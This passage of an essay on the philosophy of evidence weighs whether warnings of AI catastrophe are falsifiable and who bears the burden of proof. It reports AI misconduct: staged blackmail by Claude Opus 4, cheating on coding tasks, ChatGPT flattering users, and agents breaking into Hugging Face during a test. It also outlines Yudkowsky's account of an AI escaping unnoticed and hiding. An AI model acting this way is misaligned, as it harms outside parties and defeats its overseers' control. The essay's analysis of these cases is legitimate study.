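Bayesian reasoning needs a prior, and people disagree about priors. In one online argument about human extinction, Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky's institute, estimated that several of its staff put the probability of AI-caused doom this century, without a global pause, above 80%, whereas he put it below 20%. If two people started out 80% and 20% sure that a model had the sabotage tendency, ten clean tests would lower their estimates to about 10% and 0.7%. More tests would bring the estimates closer, but only if the tests could reveal the tendency.

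Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, proposed a way to judge tests without a prior probability. Popper had asked for serious attempts at refutation but had no satisfactory measure of how serious an attempt was. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo measures it by the test's ability to find errors. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. If the test had little chance of finding a fault, passing it is no evidence for the claim. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test".

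In the sabotage example, one clean result is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because the test had only a 30% chance of catching a dangerous model. Ten independent tests are severe because together they have a 97% chance of catching one. If a model can hide the tendency from every test, even a million clean results have no severity. Two people who started at 80% and 20% would have to agree on these figures if they agreed on what the tests could detect.

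Mayo illustrates severity with bathroom scales. If she weighs herself before and after a trip and several scales show no change, she may still doubt them, so she checks that they register a small object of known weight. Once they do, the unchanged reading is good evidence that she hasn't gained more than the object's weight.

AI developers can do something similar by deliberately training models to have a dangerous tendency and then running their tests on them. If a test exposes 30 out of 100 such models, the 30% in the example is measured rather than guessed. But the measurement holds only for tendencies like the ones the developers planted. A tendency that arose by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to expose.

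The main Bayesian objection to Mayo is that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. Suppose an auditor picks a model at random from 1,000, of which 999 are dangerous, and it passes ten tests. The tests were severe, but there's still about a 97% chance that the model is dangerous, because there are so many dangerous models that many of them pass by luck. Mayo replies that severity measures how well the tests have probed a claim and isn't meant to measure how probable the claim is.

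That reply seems fair, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs the probability. If someone knew that 999 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, ignoring that would be reckless. Nobody has such a figure for real AI systems, and severity may be the only thing the developer and its critics can agree on.

### Randall and Kokotajlo on falsifiability

On May 29, 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a blog post explaining how it intended to campaign for a shutdown of advanced AI development. In a discussion of the post on the web forum LessWrong, Barnett wrote that MIRI's theories appeared unfalsifiable because its researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster they expected. He later repeated the complaint as a co-author of *Unfalsifiable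 stories of doom*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thought Barnett was misusing the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling theory X unfalsifiable can only be short for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, which makes Y just as unfalsifiable. In his view, MIRI's theories and the optimistic ones predict the same things until it is basically too late. He thought someone who prefers the optimistic theory should say so and admit that their preference rests on priors or on trust in other people.

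Martin Randall, another forum member, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. If Jesus comes tomorrow, that confirms the first theory and refutes the second, but if he doesn't, that neither confirms nor refutes either theory. Randall was using the standard definition of "falsifiable", which makes the first theory unfalsifiable for the same reason as the claim that a sea-serpent exists.

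Kokotajlo replied that the theory that Jesus will come must give some small probability to his coming tomorrow, so each day he doesn't come is slight evidence against it, and enough such days all but refute it. The theory's probability never reaches zero, but he pointed out that the same is true of respectable theories in physics. Modern cosmology even allows a tiny probability that any sequence of experiences arises by chance in a brain formed by random fluctuations. Kokotajlo said that no observation could therefore contradict modern cosmology by Randall's definition. Randall answered that cosmologists' theories are falsifiable given their background assumption that they are not such brains.

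Randall seems right about refutation. "He will come" and "he will not come" contradict each other, but only the denial can be refuted on a particular day. Kokotajlo seems right that we use evidence to compare theories. An observation that is more probable if X is true than if Y is true supports X and counts against Y by the same ratio. If it is equally probable under both theories, it supports neither, however often people observe it.

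But two rival claims may still not be equally exposed to evidence. Suppose someone is 50% sure that Jesus will return and thinks that, if so, the chance on any given day is one in a million. After a million days, or about 2,700 years, without a return, their confidence should have fallen only to about 27%, whereas a single appearance would settle the question. The decline also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is not part of the theory itself. If a believer refuses to give a probability for any period, the passing days can't count against their claim. Kokotajlo's reply works only for people willing to supply such numbers, and they are then making a more definite claim than "he will come again".

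Randall gave a closer parallel from MIRI's own writing. He extracted several predictions from its first blog post, from 2007, about what an AI can do, such as earn money or be charismatic. He thought they had aged very well but had still been unfalsifiable, because a Claude model without charisma in 2025 wouldn't have shown that no AI can be charismatic. The predictions were claims that something is possible, and each success has since proved one of them. By Bayes' rule, they could also have lost support. If decades of effort had produced only AIs without charisma, most people would have come to doubt that an AI could be charismatic.

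Kokotajlo did find talk of falsifiability useful for judging people. He thought forecasters deserve more trust if they look for points where they disagree with others and bet on them, and less if, like fortune-tellers, they avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong. He thought MIRI did better at this than the average intellectual, though not as well as some other people who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo considers his views a less extreme version of MIRI's, so worrying about AI can't by itself be what makes a view unfalsifiable.

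Another participant used Bayes' rule to argue that MIRI's theory must have made predictions, whether or not anyone had written them down. MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, the participant argued, those observations must have been more probable under their theory than under its rivals, and different observations would have made them less confident. One reply was that people can also change their minds by thinking, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem without new observations. That is a fair answer, but it explains only the confidence that came from thinking. One participant who had grown more pessimistic did offer predictions, including that people would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. A theory that most specialists accept would refute that prediction.

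### What a "10% chance of catastrophe" rules out

Putting a number on a claim makes it more definite, but not always falsifiable. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that an AI will kill at least a million people by 2035. Neither outcome would refute the forecast, because it gave one a 10% chance and the other 90%. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be strictly refuted.

Popper discussed the problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). The claim that a coin has an even chance of landing heads is compatible with any finite series of tosses, including a thousand heads in a row. For endless tossing, the claim means that for every margin, however narrow, there is some point after which the share of heads stays within that margin of one half. This is an all-and-some statement, so no finite record can prove or refute it.

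Yet physicists test theories of this kind all the time, so Popper proposed a rule of method that they should treat a large, reproducible deviation as a refutation and never attribute it to chance. Following this rule is a decision that logic doesn't require, like testers' decision in advance about how many failures would make them reject a stated failure rate.

Popper's rule needs an experiment that people can repeat. He later thought that a single event could have a probability, as a tendency of the conditions that produce it, but people still test that tendency by recreating those conditions, and nobody can rerun the years to 2035. A single outcome is also very weak evidence about a low probability. If 2035 ends without a catastrophe, the result favors someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by a ratio of only 99 to 90.

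Forecasters have a partial answer, which is to score many forecasts together. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that is still in wide use. For a forecast p of an event that either happens (o = 1) or doesn't (o = 0), the simplest version is:

(p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event happens. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% expects an average score of 0.09 if they say so, about 0.098 if they say 1%, and 0.25 if they say 50%.

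A record of many forecasts can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, which a single outcome cannot. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, about 20 should happen. If 60 happen, the forecaster's figures are wrong by any sensible version of Popper's rule, because the chance of that many would be less than one in a trillion if the figures were correct. If about 20 happen, the forecaster has earned some trust.

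However, that trust may not extend to forecasts of an unprecedented disaster, because the 200 events were probably things like elections and product launches. The forecast Barnett disputed is harder to score than most because it covers the whole century, and if AI does cause human extinction, nobody will be alive to score it.

Forecasters can get around some of this by saying in advance how earlier events would change their estimate. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that AI agents will black out a large city by the end of 2028, and says a blackout would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 30%. By the averaging rule, their estimate must fall to 5% if there is no blackout by then, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. People can score the blackout forecast in 2029, along with others like it. If there has been no blackout and the forecaster still says 10%,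 they should explain what else they learned that doubled the estimate from 5%.

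## The argument that unfalsifiable warnings can be dismissed

Some people think governments can ignore warnings of AI catastrophe because nothing could ever show the warnings to be false. Written out in full, the argument runs:

- A claim is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it.
- No possible observation would refute the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.
- Governments should give weight only to scientific claims.
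- Therefore governments should give no weight to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

People who argue this way usually leave out the premise that governments can ignore unfalsifiable warnings. Unstated premises are normal in conversation. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to analyze guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and about 96% relied on at least one. But the conclusion here depends on the missing premise, which is hard to defend. Popper proposed falsifiability as a boundary for empirical science, which does not determine what a government should plan for. Foreign ministries change their codes even though no failed search for a leak could prove that nobody is reading their diplomatic cables.

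A more defensible argument would be that governments should give untestable claims less weight. That would justify giving less weight to warnings about AI, but not dismissing them.

### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he told a podcast host that he had felt compelled to write it because the world had gone hysterical over AI.

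Andreessen asked people who warn that AI will destroy humanity, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone could tell that the danger was getting close. He thought they had hardly any answer except that nobody can prove it won't happen, and he called their position unscientific. His questions are fair, and someone who claims only that "an AI will cause a catastrophe" has no good answer to them. But his argument requires every warning to be unfalsifiable, and a forecast that AI will kill a million people by 2035 would be falsified if those deaths had not occurred by then.

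A revised version of *Why They Disagree*, from September 2026, lays out Andreessen's argument step by step. Language models reconstructed it from his interview with Fridman, not from the essay, and Truong and colleagues describe arguments without judging whether they are sound. In the reconstruction, Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, are religious speculation rather than science because they lack testable hypotheses and predictive models. He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also thinks the warnings contradict themselves, because they describe an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course.

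A claim cannot be both unfalsifiable and self-contradictory, because an unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation and a self-contradictory one is compatible with none. If Andreessen is right that the warnings contradict themselves, they are false, and we don't need an experiment to show it. Perhaps he meant that some warnings are unfalsifiable and others self-contradictory.

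The contradiction also seems to come from confusing skill with aims. A chess program that can beat every human will keep playing for checkmate while the building burns down. Similarly, an AI could be superb at planning and still pursue a goal that its makers specified badly.

Andreessen also argued in the essay that it is a "category error" to think AI could decide to kill humanity. If that were right, it would be a much better reason to dismiss the warnings than the difficulty of testing them. But an AI agent does not have to be alive, or decide anything in the human sense, to break into a company's servers.

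### What the founders of Mechanize ask for

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training their models and hopes eventually to automate all work. They open *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from November 2025, by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their business depends on AI progress, as do many of Andreessen's investments, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. These interests are reasons to check the claims carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

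They argue against the theory behind that book. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody watching early evolution could have predicted that humans would love ice cream. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, training will leave a powerful AI with preferences that are just as hard to predict and very different from ours, and the AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

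Barnett and his co-authors ask for a theory that already has supporting evidence and makes predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a rogue superintelligence as evidence. Their request for a tested theory seems sensible. Astronomers trusted the calculation that led to Neptune because Newton's theory had passed many tests on planets they could see.

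In a discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily "logical rather than empirical", because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way to deceive their trainers that current models could not carry out, that is reason enough to worry about future models. But a valid argument is only as well supported as its premises, and a premise such as "training will give AIs lasting goals of their own" is a claim about the world that needs evidence.

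Yudkowsky and Soares do explain why they discount some evidence. They say a chatbot's insistence that it is friendly tells us little, because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and his co-authors reply that people could doubt any good behavior in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be plotting to poison everyone. One could even say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the poison plot seriously without specific evidence, and Barnett and his co-authors think the idea that AIs everywhere are secretly planning murder deserves the same response.

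The example supports the modest point that a possibility needs something in its favor before people act on it. But a generous coworker and a poisoner would bring the same cookies, so the cookies are no evidence either way. A poisoning plot is implausible because people have shared food in offices very often and poisoners have been extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could take over if they tried. Some specific evidence about AI does exist, including the staged blackmail and the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is evidence of misconduct and not of a plan to kill everyone.

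Barnett and his co-authors also complain both that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can accommodate any observation and that observations count against it, which are hard to combine. They say the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet this rarely if ever happens, even though millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence counts against it.

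S.K., who replied to the essay point by point on LessWrong, denies that the theory predicts harmful behavior from today's models. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so one with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, the millions of harmless conversations don't count against the theory. But good behavior by today's models also can't distinguish the theory from its rivals, which is close to Barnett and his co-authors' complaint.

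### True theories that nobody could test

People who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker, knowing nothing of the world outside, would see that things fall down. If one of them proposed Newton's theory that all objects attract one another, it would sound stranger than "things fall down". The others would never have seen two cups drift together, and the theory would seem to make no prediction that anyone in the bunker could check. A critic who dismissed it as unfalsifiable would be dismissing a true theory.

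Someone who works on the theory of AI risk offered this example on a web forum while looking for true theories that people in a given position could not have tested. Another participant pointed out that the bunker dwellers could test this one. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in a closed room, without needing to see the sky. The bunker dwellers would lack a reason to think of the theory, not a way to test it. The person who proposed the example accepted that the objection defeated it.

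The objection is more useful than the original example because it shows how a testable theory can look untestable to people who have not thought hard about how to test it. Someone who calls a warning about AI unfalsifiable may have found a real defect, or may only have noticed that nobody has yet devised a way to test the warning.

A better example is the distant future of the universe. According to a widely held view, in about 100 billion years our galaxy will have merged with its neighbors, and all the others will have moved permanently out of sight. Astronomers living then would see only one galaxy. Billions of others would still exist, but no experiment those astronomers ran could reveal them.

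An untestable theory can be true, but examples don't show how often this happens. Anyone can collect them by starting from theories now known to be true and imagining observers who could not check them. This method leaves out untestable theories that were false, like Popper's example of a spell for summoning the Devil, and there may be far more of those.

One participant argued, much as Kokotajlo did, that if a theory is unfalsifiable, so is its denial, and that it makes no sense to count unfalsifiability against both. The argument holds for the vanished galaxies, since the future astronomers could not refute "there are no other galaxies" either, but it fails for sea-serpents and for the undated warning about AI.

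The questioner still thought that distrusting unfalsifiable theories was often a good defense against motivated reasoning and conspiracy theories. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can treat every missing document as proof of a cover-up. This distrust depends on how people defend a theory, so it is fairer to apply it after looking at what they have predicted.

### What the warnings predict about earlier systems

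In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior in existing models. These include Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They write that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and very unlike what people should expect if it were easy to make AIs nice.

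Barnett and his co-authors read the same list as evidence for human drives. They point out that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was human too. They add that such behavior is rare. When both sides can claim the same evidence, probably neither side said beforehand what an alien drive would look like.

S.K. suggests some better candidates. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, and S.K. sees a related quirk in two Claude models. Few humans behave like this. The spirals are evidence that training can produce drives nobody intended, but very weak evidence that those drives would lead a more capable model to kill people.

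The theory also may not depend much on the word "alien". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called it a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent could cause a disaster through ordinary selfishness. S.K. adds that if AIs have human drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism. Replacing "alien" with "human" therefore makes the theory less strange, but its conclusion is still almost as worrying.

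The dispute over training is easier to test. S.K. thinks AIs learn to pursue whatever their training happened to reward, which may differ from what their makers wanted. Users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery with their approval, although the flattery broke OpenAI's written rules.

Barnett and his co-authors think training is much more precise than evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through the genome, which contains very little information by comparison, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They compare training to upbringing, and say that a child raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly grow up to condemn it. "You do get what you train for," they write. S.K. replies that a child raised where everybody condemns sex outside marriage is not almost certain to grow up condemning it.

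Researchers can settle much of this dispute with existing models. Kutasov and colleagues' attempts to train misbehavior out of Claude Sonnet 4 are weak evidence against both sides, because the first mostly failed and a later one nearly succeeded on the staged tests.

Yudkowsky had also described an escape in some detail in his 2023 interview with Fridman. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct his account, an AI that can find security flaws will get onto the internet directly rather than ask a human for help, because asking is slow and could alert people. He says it will then move to computers where nobody is watching, hide its escape, and improve itself until it can kill everyone.

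The break-in at Hugging Face fits the early steps of his account, but the agents were apparently trying to do well on a hacking test, not looking for somewhere to improve themselves unobserved. The incident supports the claim that capable agents will get around restrictions, but it gives little support to the claim about what they would do afterward.

A few people have named an observation that would change their minds. *AI 17 The Litany*, a LessWrong post, records a discussion of which single experiment would lower the probability of doom to under 1%. One participant could think of none that wasn't either very dangerous or absurdly unlikely to bring good news. A speaker in the discussion also said they would accept a probability below 1%, and conclude that "something was very deeply wrong" with their view of the world, if an AI could write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics and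 we were not all dead within six months.

This warning is falsifiable, though "non-trivial" gives the speaker some room. A skeptic might argue that the six months are already over, and the speaker might reply that no paper has yet been good enough to start the six-month period. Andreessen's claim that such people have no testable hypothesis is too broad, but he was right about those who can't name any test.

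### Whether optimism meets the same standard

If "AI will turn out fine" means that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe, it is falsifiable, while the undated warning that one eventually will is not. A rule that governments should weigh only falsifiable claims would therefore require them to consider the optimistic claim and ignore its exact denial, although one of the two must be true. This makes the rule a poor guide to policy.

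Barnett and his co-authors' own demand is fairer, because optimists can also meet it by predicting something about earlier systems. The founders of Mechanize do so. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare this to Microsoft's position now, since nobody could easily shut the company down and it could not easily take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems during this period. They think this has already worked, because developers found and patched faults in successive models, and GPT-5 is far more controllable than GPT-1.

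The incident at Hugging Face tests that prediction, with mixed results. OpenAI corrected the problem afterward, but its staff had let the tests continue after an alert in June. The prediction requires people to notice problems in time, not just eventually.

Optimists can also make their view unfalsifiable. The commenter who defended logical arguments complained that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behavior, critics say the experiment induced it. Sometimes the critics are right. But if they treat ordinary good behavior as evidence against the warnings and dismiss all bad behavior as staged, rare or merely human, then nothing short of a catastrophe could count against their optimism.

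Scholarly reviews suggest that testability is only a small part of the disagreement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, evaluates three arguments common in the popular media: that talk of catastrophe distracts from present problems, that the real trouble is human frailty, and that there will be checkpoints where people can intervene. None of the three is that the warnings can't be tested. The checkpoint argument closely resembles Mechanize's prediction.

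Truong and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk start mostly from causal claims and forecasts, and rarely from values. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagrees with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun forecasts that AI will improve gradually, reaching the intelligence of a cat first, so developers can add safeguards as they go. That forecast could turn out to be wrong well before any catastrophe.

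Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, Popper's example of something that a law forbids. The comparison has a weakness. Engineers can expose a fake perpetual motion machine by measuring the energy that goes in and comes out, but a century of successful control wouldn't refute Yampolskiy, since control might fail the next year. His warning really is unfalsifiable, but it could still be correct.

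The researchers conclude that Andreessen and Yudkowsky's apparent dispute about the future is partly a dispute about what counts as evidence. By contrast, they say the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy comes down to questions that people could research. All these findings come from guests on a single podcast, and language models did the sorting.

In the revised version of the paper, which has more data, the researchers found no significant difference across all topics in the kinds of premises the two sides used, after accounting for topic. The first version had seemed to support Andreessen's picture of the debate. On existential risk, 47.7% of the optimists' premises were factual, while the pessimists relied more on causal claims and forecasts.

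### Less weight or no weight

Suppose someone assigns a 20% probability to the theory that training produces alien drives, and 80% to the theory that it makes AIs reliably decent. Before testing a new model, supporters of the decency theory say there is a 90% chance that it will behave well. Supporters of the alien theory, who want to be able to explain any result, say 50%. If the model behaves well, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the alien theory from 20% to about 12%. If it behaves badly, the probability rises to about 56%.

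A theory that fits every result equally well becomes less credible relative to a rival whose risky prediction proved correct. The complaint about unfalsifiable warnings is sound on this point whenever people can show that the rival predicted the result better. Good behavior that both theories predicted would not favor either, so it matters whether S.K. is right that even dangerous AIs would behave well while they are weak.

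Barnett and his co-authors complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would get language models to behave in a friendly way. This is a reason for less confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings, and how much less depends on what they had predicted before those models existed. Anyone who thinks they explained away a failed prediction should also trust their next forecast less.

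Ignoring the warnings makes sense only if they are so unlikely to be true that no precaution is worth taking. In the example, one good result lowered the probability to 12%, and even several more would not lower it to zero. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and thinks nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. People may disagree about what probability is low enough to ignore, but being hard to test does not make a theory that unlikely.

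Dismissing the warnings altogether therefore requires evidence that they are false or extremely improbable. Barnett and his co-authors offer some, including their argument that training is far more precise than evolution. They are concerned about flattery and cheating by AI systems, because existing models already do both. But they conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas are "a poor basis" for public policy. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends on whether they are right about training, which researchers can investigate.

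## Who should have to make testable claims

Researchers may one day settle how precisely training shapes an AI, but companies and governments are making decisions now. People who think the risk is small tend to ask for evidence of danger, and people who think it is large tend to ask for evidence of safety. If neither side produces evidence, decisions favor whichever side put the burden of proof on the other.

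### Three duties

Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI agent order its medicines, and a pharmacist objects that the agent could confuse two drugs with similar names. If someone replies that "the burden is on her", they could mean several things.

The reply could be about the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons. If the pharmacist gives none, the hospital's view stands. One reason she might give is that nurses have confused the two drugs before and the agent reads the same labels. The reply could also be about the burden of testability, the duty to make a claim that some observation could count against. For example, she might predict that the agent will mix up the drugs at least once in 1,000 trial orders. Or the reply could be about who has to hold back until the matter is settled. Either the hospital waits for the trial, or it switches the agent on while she goes on objecting.

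A person can meet one of these duties without the others. The nurses' mistakes are a reason to worry even if the pharmacist predicts nothing. An astrologer who predicts a flood on May 3 makes a testable claim without giving a reason for it. Criminal courts separate the burden of proof from the duty to hold back. In many countries a judge can keep a defendant in custody until trial, but the prosecution still has to prove the charge. Similarly, the hospital can wait a week without admitting that the pharmacist is right.

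When the news site The Free Press reprinted the economist Tyler Cowen's essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* in 2023, the editor's introduction quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Hinton thought companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. His proposal doesn't include a test for when a company understands enough, and without one the pause would have no defined end.

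### Asking those who warn

A danger that anyone could think of in a minute may take a year to rule out. If ten people each propose one scenario a day, and each scenario takes an investigator a week, checking them all would occupy 70 investigators permanently. So it seems fair that people who want others to investigate a danger, or to stop what they are doing because of it, should give reasons for picking that danger from all the rest.

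Precautions also have downsides. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce the risk. It argues that talk of extinction distracts from harms we can already see, and that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence.

Cowen made a more specific demand on the podcast EconTalk in 2023. He invited Yudkowsky and people who share his view to publish a model of how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, so that others could examine its assumptions. He said that nobody had produced one in some 20 years of serious discussion. He thought that Yudkowsky and the others instead wrote very long pieces that stacked up arguments and raised anxiety.

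A contributor to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum discussion of the interview, asked what such a model would have looked like 10 million years ago. Suppose someone had warned that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Chimpanzees and ground sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. There was no trend to extrapolate, so the warning would have rested on speculation like "what if they invent weapons?"

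The example shows that a warning can be true even if it comes without a testable model. Like the vanished galaxies, it was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often such warnings come true. It also doesn't justify giving a warning without reasons, since "they might invent weapons" is a reason.

Some people have tried to meet Cowen's demand. The economist Klaus Prettner and a colleague wrote a paper modeling economic growth under several scenarios of existential risk. In a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the colleague wrote that conference audiences received the paper well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. The paper may have had faults, but critics can't reasonably complain that nobody publishes models if journals reject them without review.

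The argument from unlimited possibilities justifies screening warnings, and Hansson's tests are one easy way to do that. It doesn't justify ignoring a warning that passes the screening. It also assumes that going ahead needs no defense, which people on the other side deny.

### Asking those who build or vouch

There are three reasons to expect the hospital to make its case first. Its agent can't confuse any drugs until the hospital switches it on. The hospital and its supplier know things the pharmacist does not, such as how the agent did in earlier trials. And if they are wrong, the patients suffer, though nobody consulted them.

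All three applied to OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had chosen to run the test, only OpenAI had the records showing whose agents they were, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it.

A person who vouches for a system has a similar duty, because other people rely on what they say. If an auditor certifies the agent, a second hospital may buy it without a trial. A podcast guest who says AI will probably be fine owes listeners reasons, but exposes them to much less risk.

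Since 1938, American companies have had to give the government evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues for something similar in AI. Because some failures would be irreversible, he calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric" and wants researchers to examine every safety claim as though it were false. He quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who asks for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

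Nobody can prove a general-purpose system safe in every use, so a government that required such proof would in effect ban these systems. But it is reasonable to require developers to give evidence for claims that are limited in scope or that state a failure rate, and whoever requires the evidence should say how much is enough.

Delay will also harm the hospital's patients if the agent would prevent more mistakes than it makes. A company that holds back alone may fall behind a less careful competitor, and Cowen makes the same point about the United States and China.

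People who campaign to stop AI are also acting, and if they succeed, they can harm people who had no say. A ban might delay a treatment that a patient needs, for example. So the argument that those who act must justify themselves applies to campaigners as well as companies, but the argument about information does not, because campaigners seldom have private test results. That difference is a good reason to ask more of the developer, who can run the trials and release the records, than of the pharmacist, who can only say what she expects the trials to show.

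### Häggström's mirror image

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, coined the word "vulgopopperianism" in 2017 for a misuse of the swan example. A vulgopopperian knows a little about Popper and likes the asymmetry between white and black swans. Given two competing hypotheses, he finds a similar asymmetry that puts all or nearly all of the burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and he assumes the other is true until someone meets that burden.

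Häggström's example is a pair of hypotheses about superintelligence, which he called H1 and H2:

- H1: achieving superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not get there by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: achieving it is relatively easy, and human technology can get there by 2100 if nobody obstructs progress.

In 2016 two of Häggström's colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a seminar criticizing worries about superintelligence. By his account, they treated a superintelligent AI like a black swan. Building one would refute H1, but until then people could accept H1 as correct. They dismissed evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". That evidence included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure to faster hardware, which they rejected after naming one possible complication.

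Häggström then imagined an opponent who dislikes H1 just as much. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, such as a theorem that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until somebody demonstrates such an obstacle, the opponent accepts H2 and dismisses H1 as a mere logical possibility. Häggström thought this view was exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues' view, and that people should ask for evidence on both hypotheses.

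The asymmetry his colleagues noticed is real, though smaller than in the swan example. If a superintelligence were built by 2100, that would prove it was within reach, but a defender of H1 could still attribute it to extreme luck. If none were built by then, a defender of H2 could say that governments had obstructed progress. But knowing which observation would settle a question is not evidence for any particular answer. A detective may know that a confession would settle a case, but that is no reason to assume the suspect is innocent when the fingerprints point to guilt.

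People who claim that a risk is small should give reasons, as should people who claim that it is large. In an online exchange, Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the worry that a black hole at the CERN collider would destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this was extremely unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

One objection to treating both sides alike is that it may give silly claims too much credit. Popper's spell for summoning the Devil and its denial are competing hypotheses, and nobody thinks they deserve equal consideration. But we have reasons to doubt the spell, such as the long record of magic that did not work. Häggström can accept any amount of doubt that comes from evidence, and objects only to doubt that comes from deciding that the other side must make testable claims first.

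### Whether ignorance favors going ahead

Cowen's essay first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody can predict where a technology as important as AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusted long arguments about the future. He thought people become more pessimistic the longer they argue, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

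Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander discussed three possible better versions of Cowen's argument.

Cowen might mean that inventions have almost never killed everyone, so we should start from a very low probability. Alexander answered that people can choose whichever comparison suits them. He counted a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species of human ancestor emerged and wiped out its predecessor.

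Or Cowen might mean that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred outcomes and therefore has a 1% chance. That follows only if the outcomes are equally likely. Alexander imagined an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and if we counted outcomes this way, anyone could lower the estimated chance that they kill us by thinking of other harmless reasons for the visit.

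Finally, Cowen might mean that an unproven scenario counts as impossible. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was also no evidence that it didn't.

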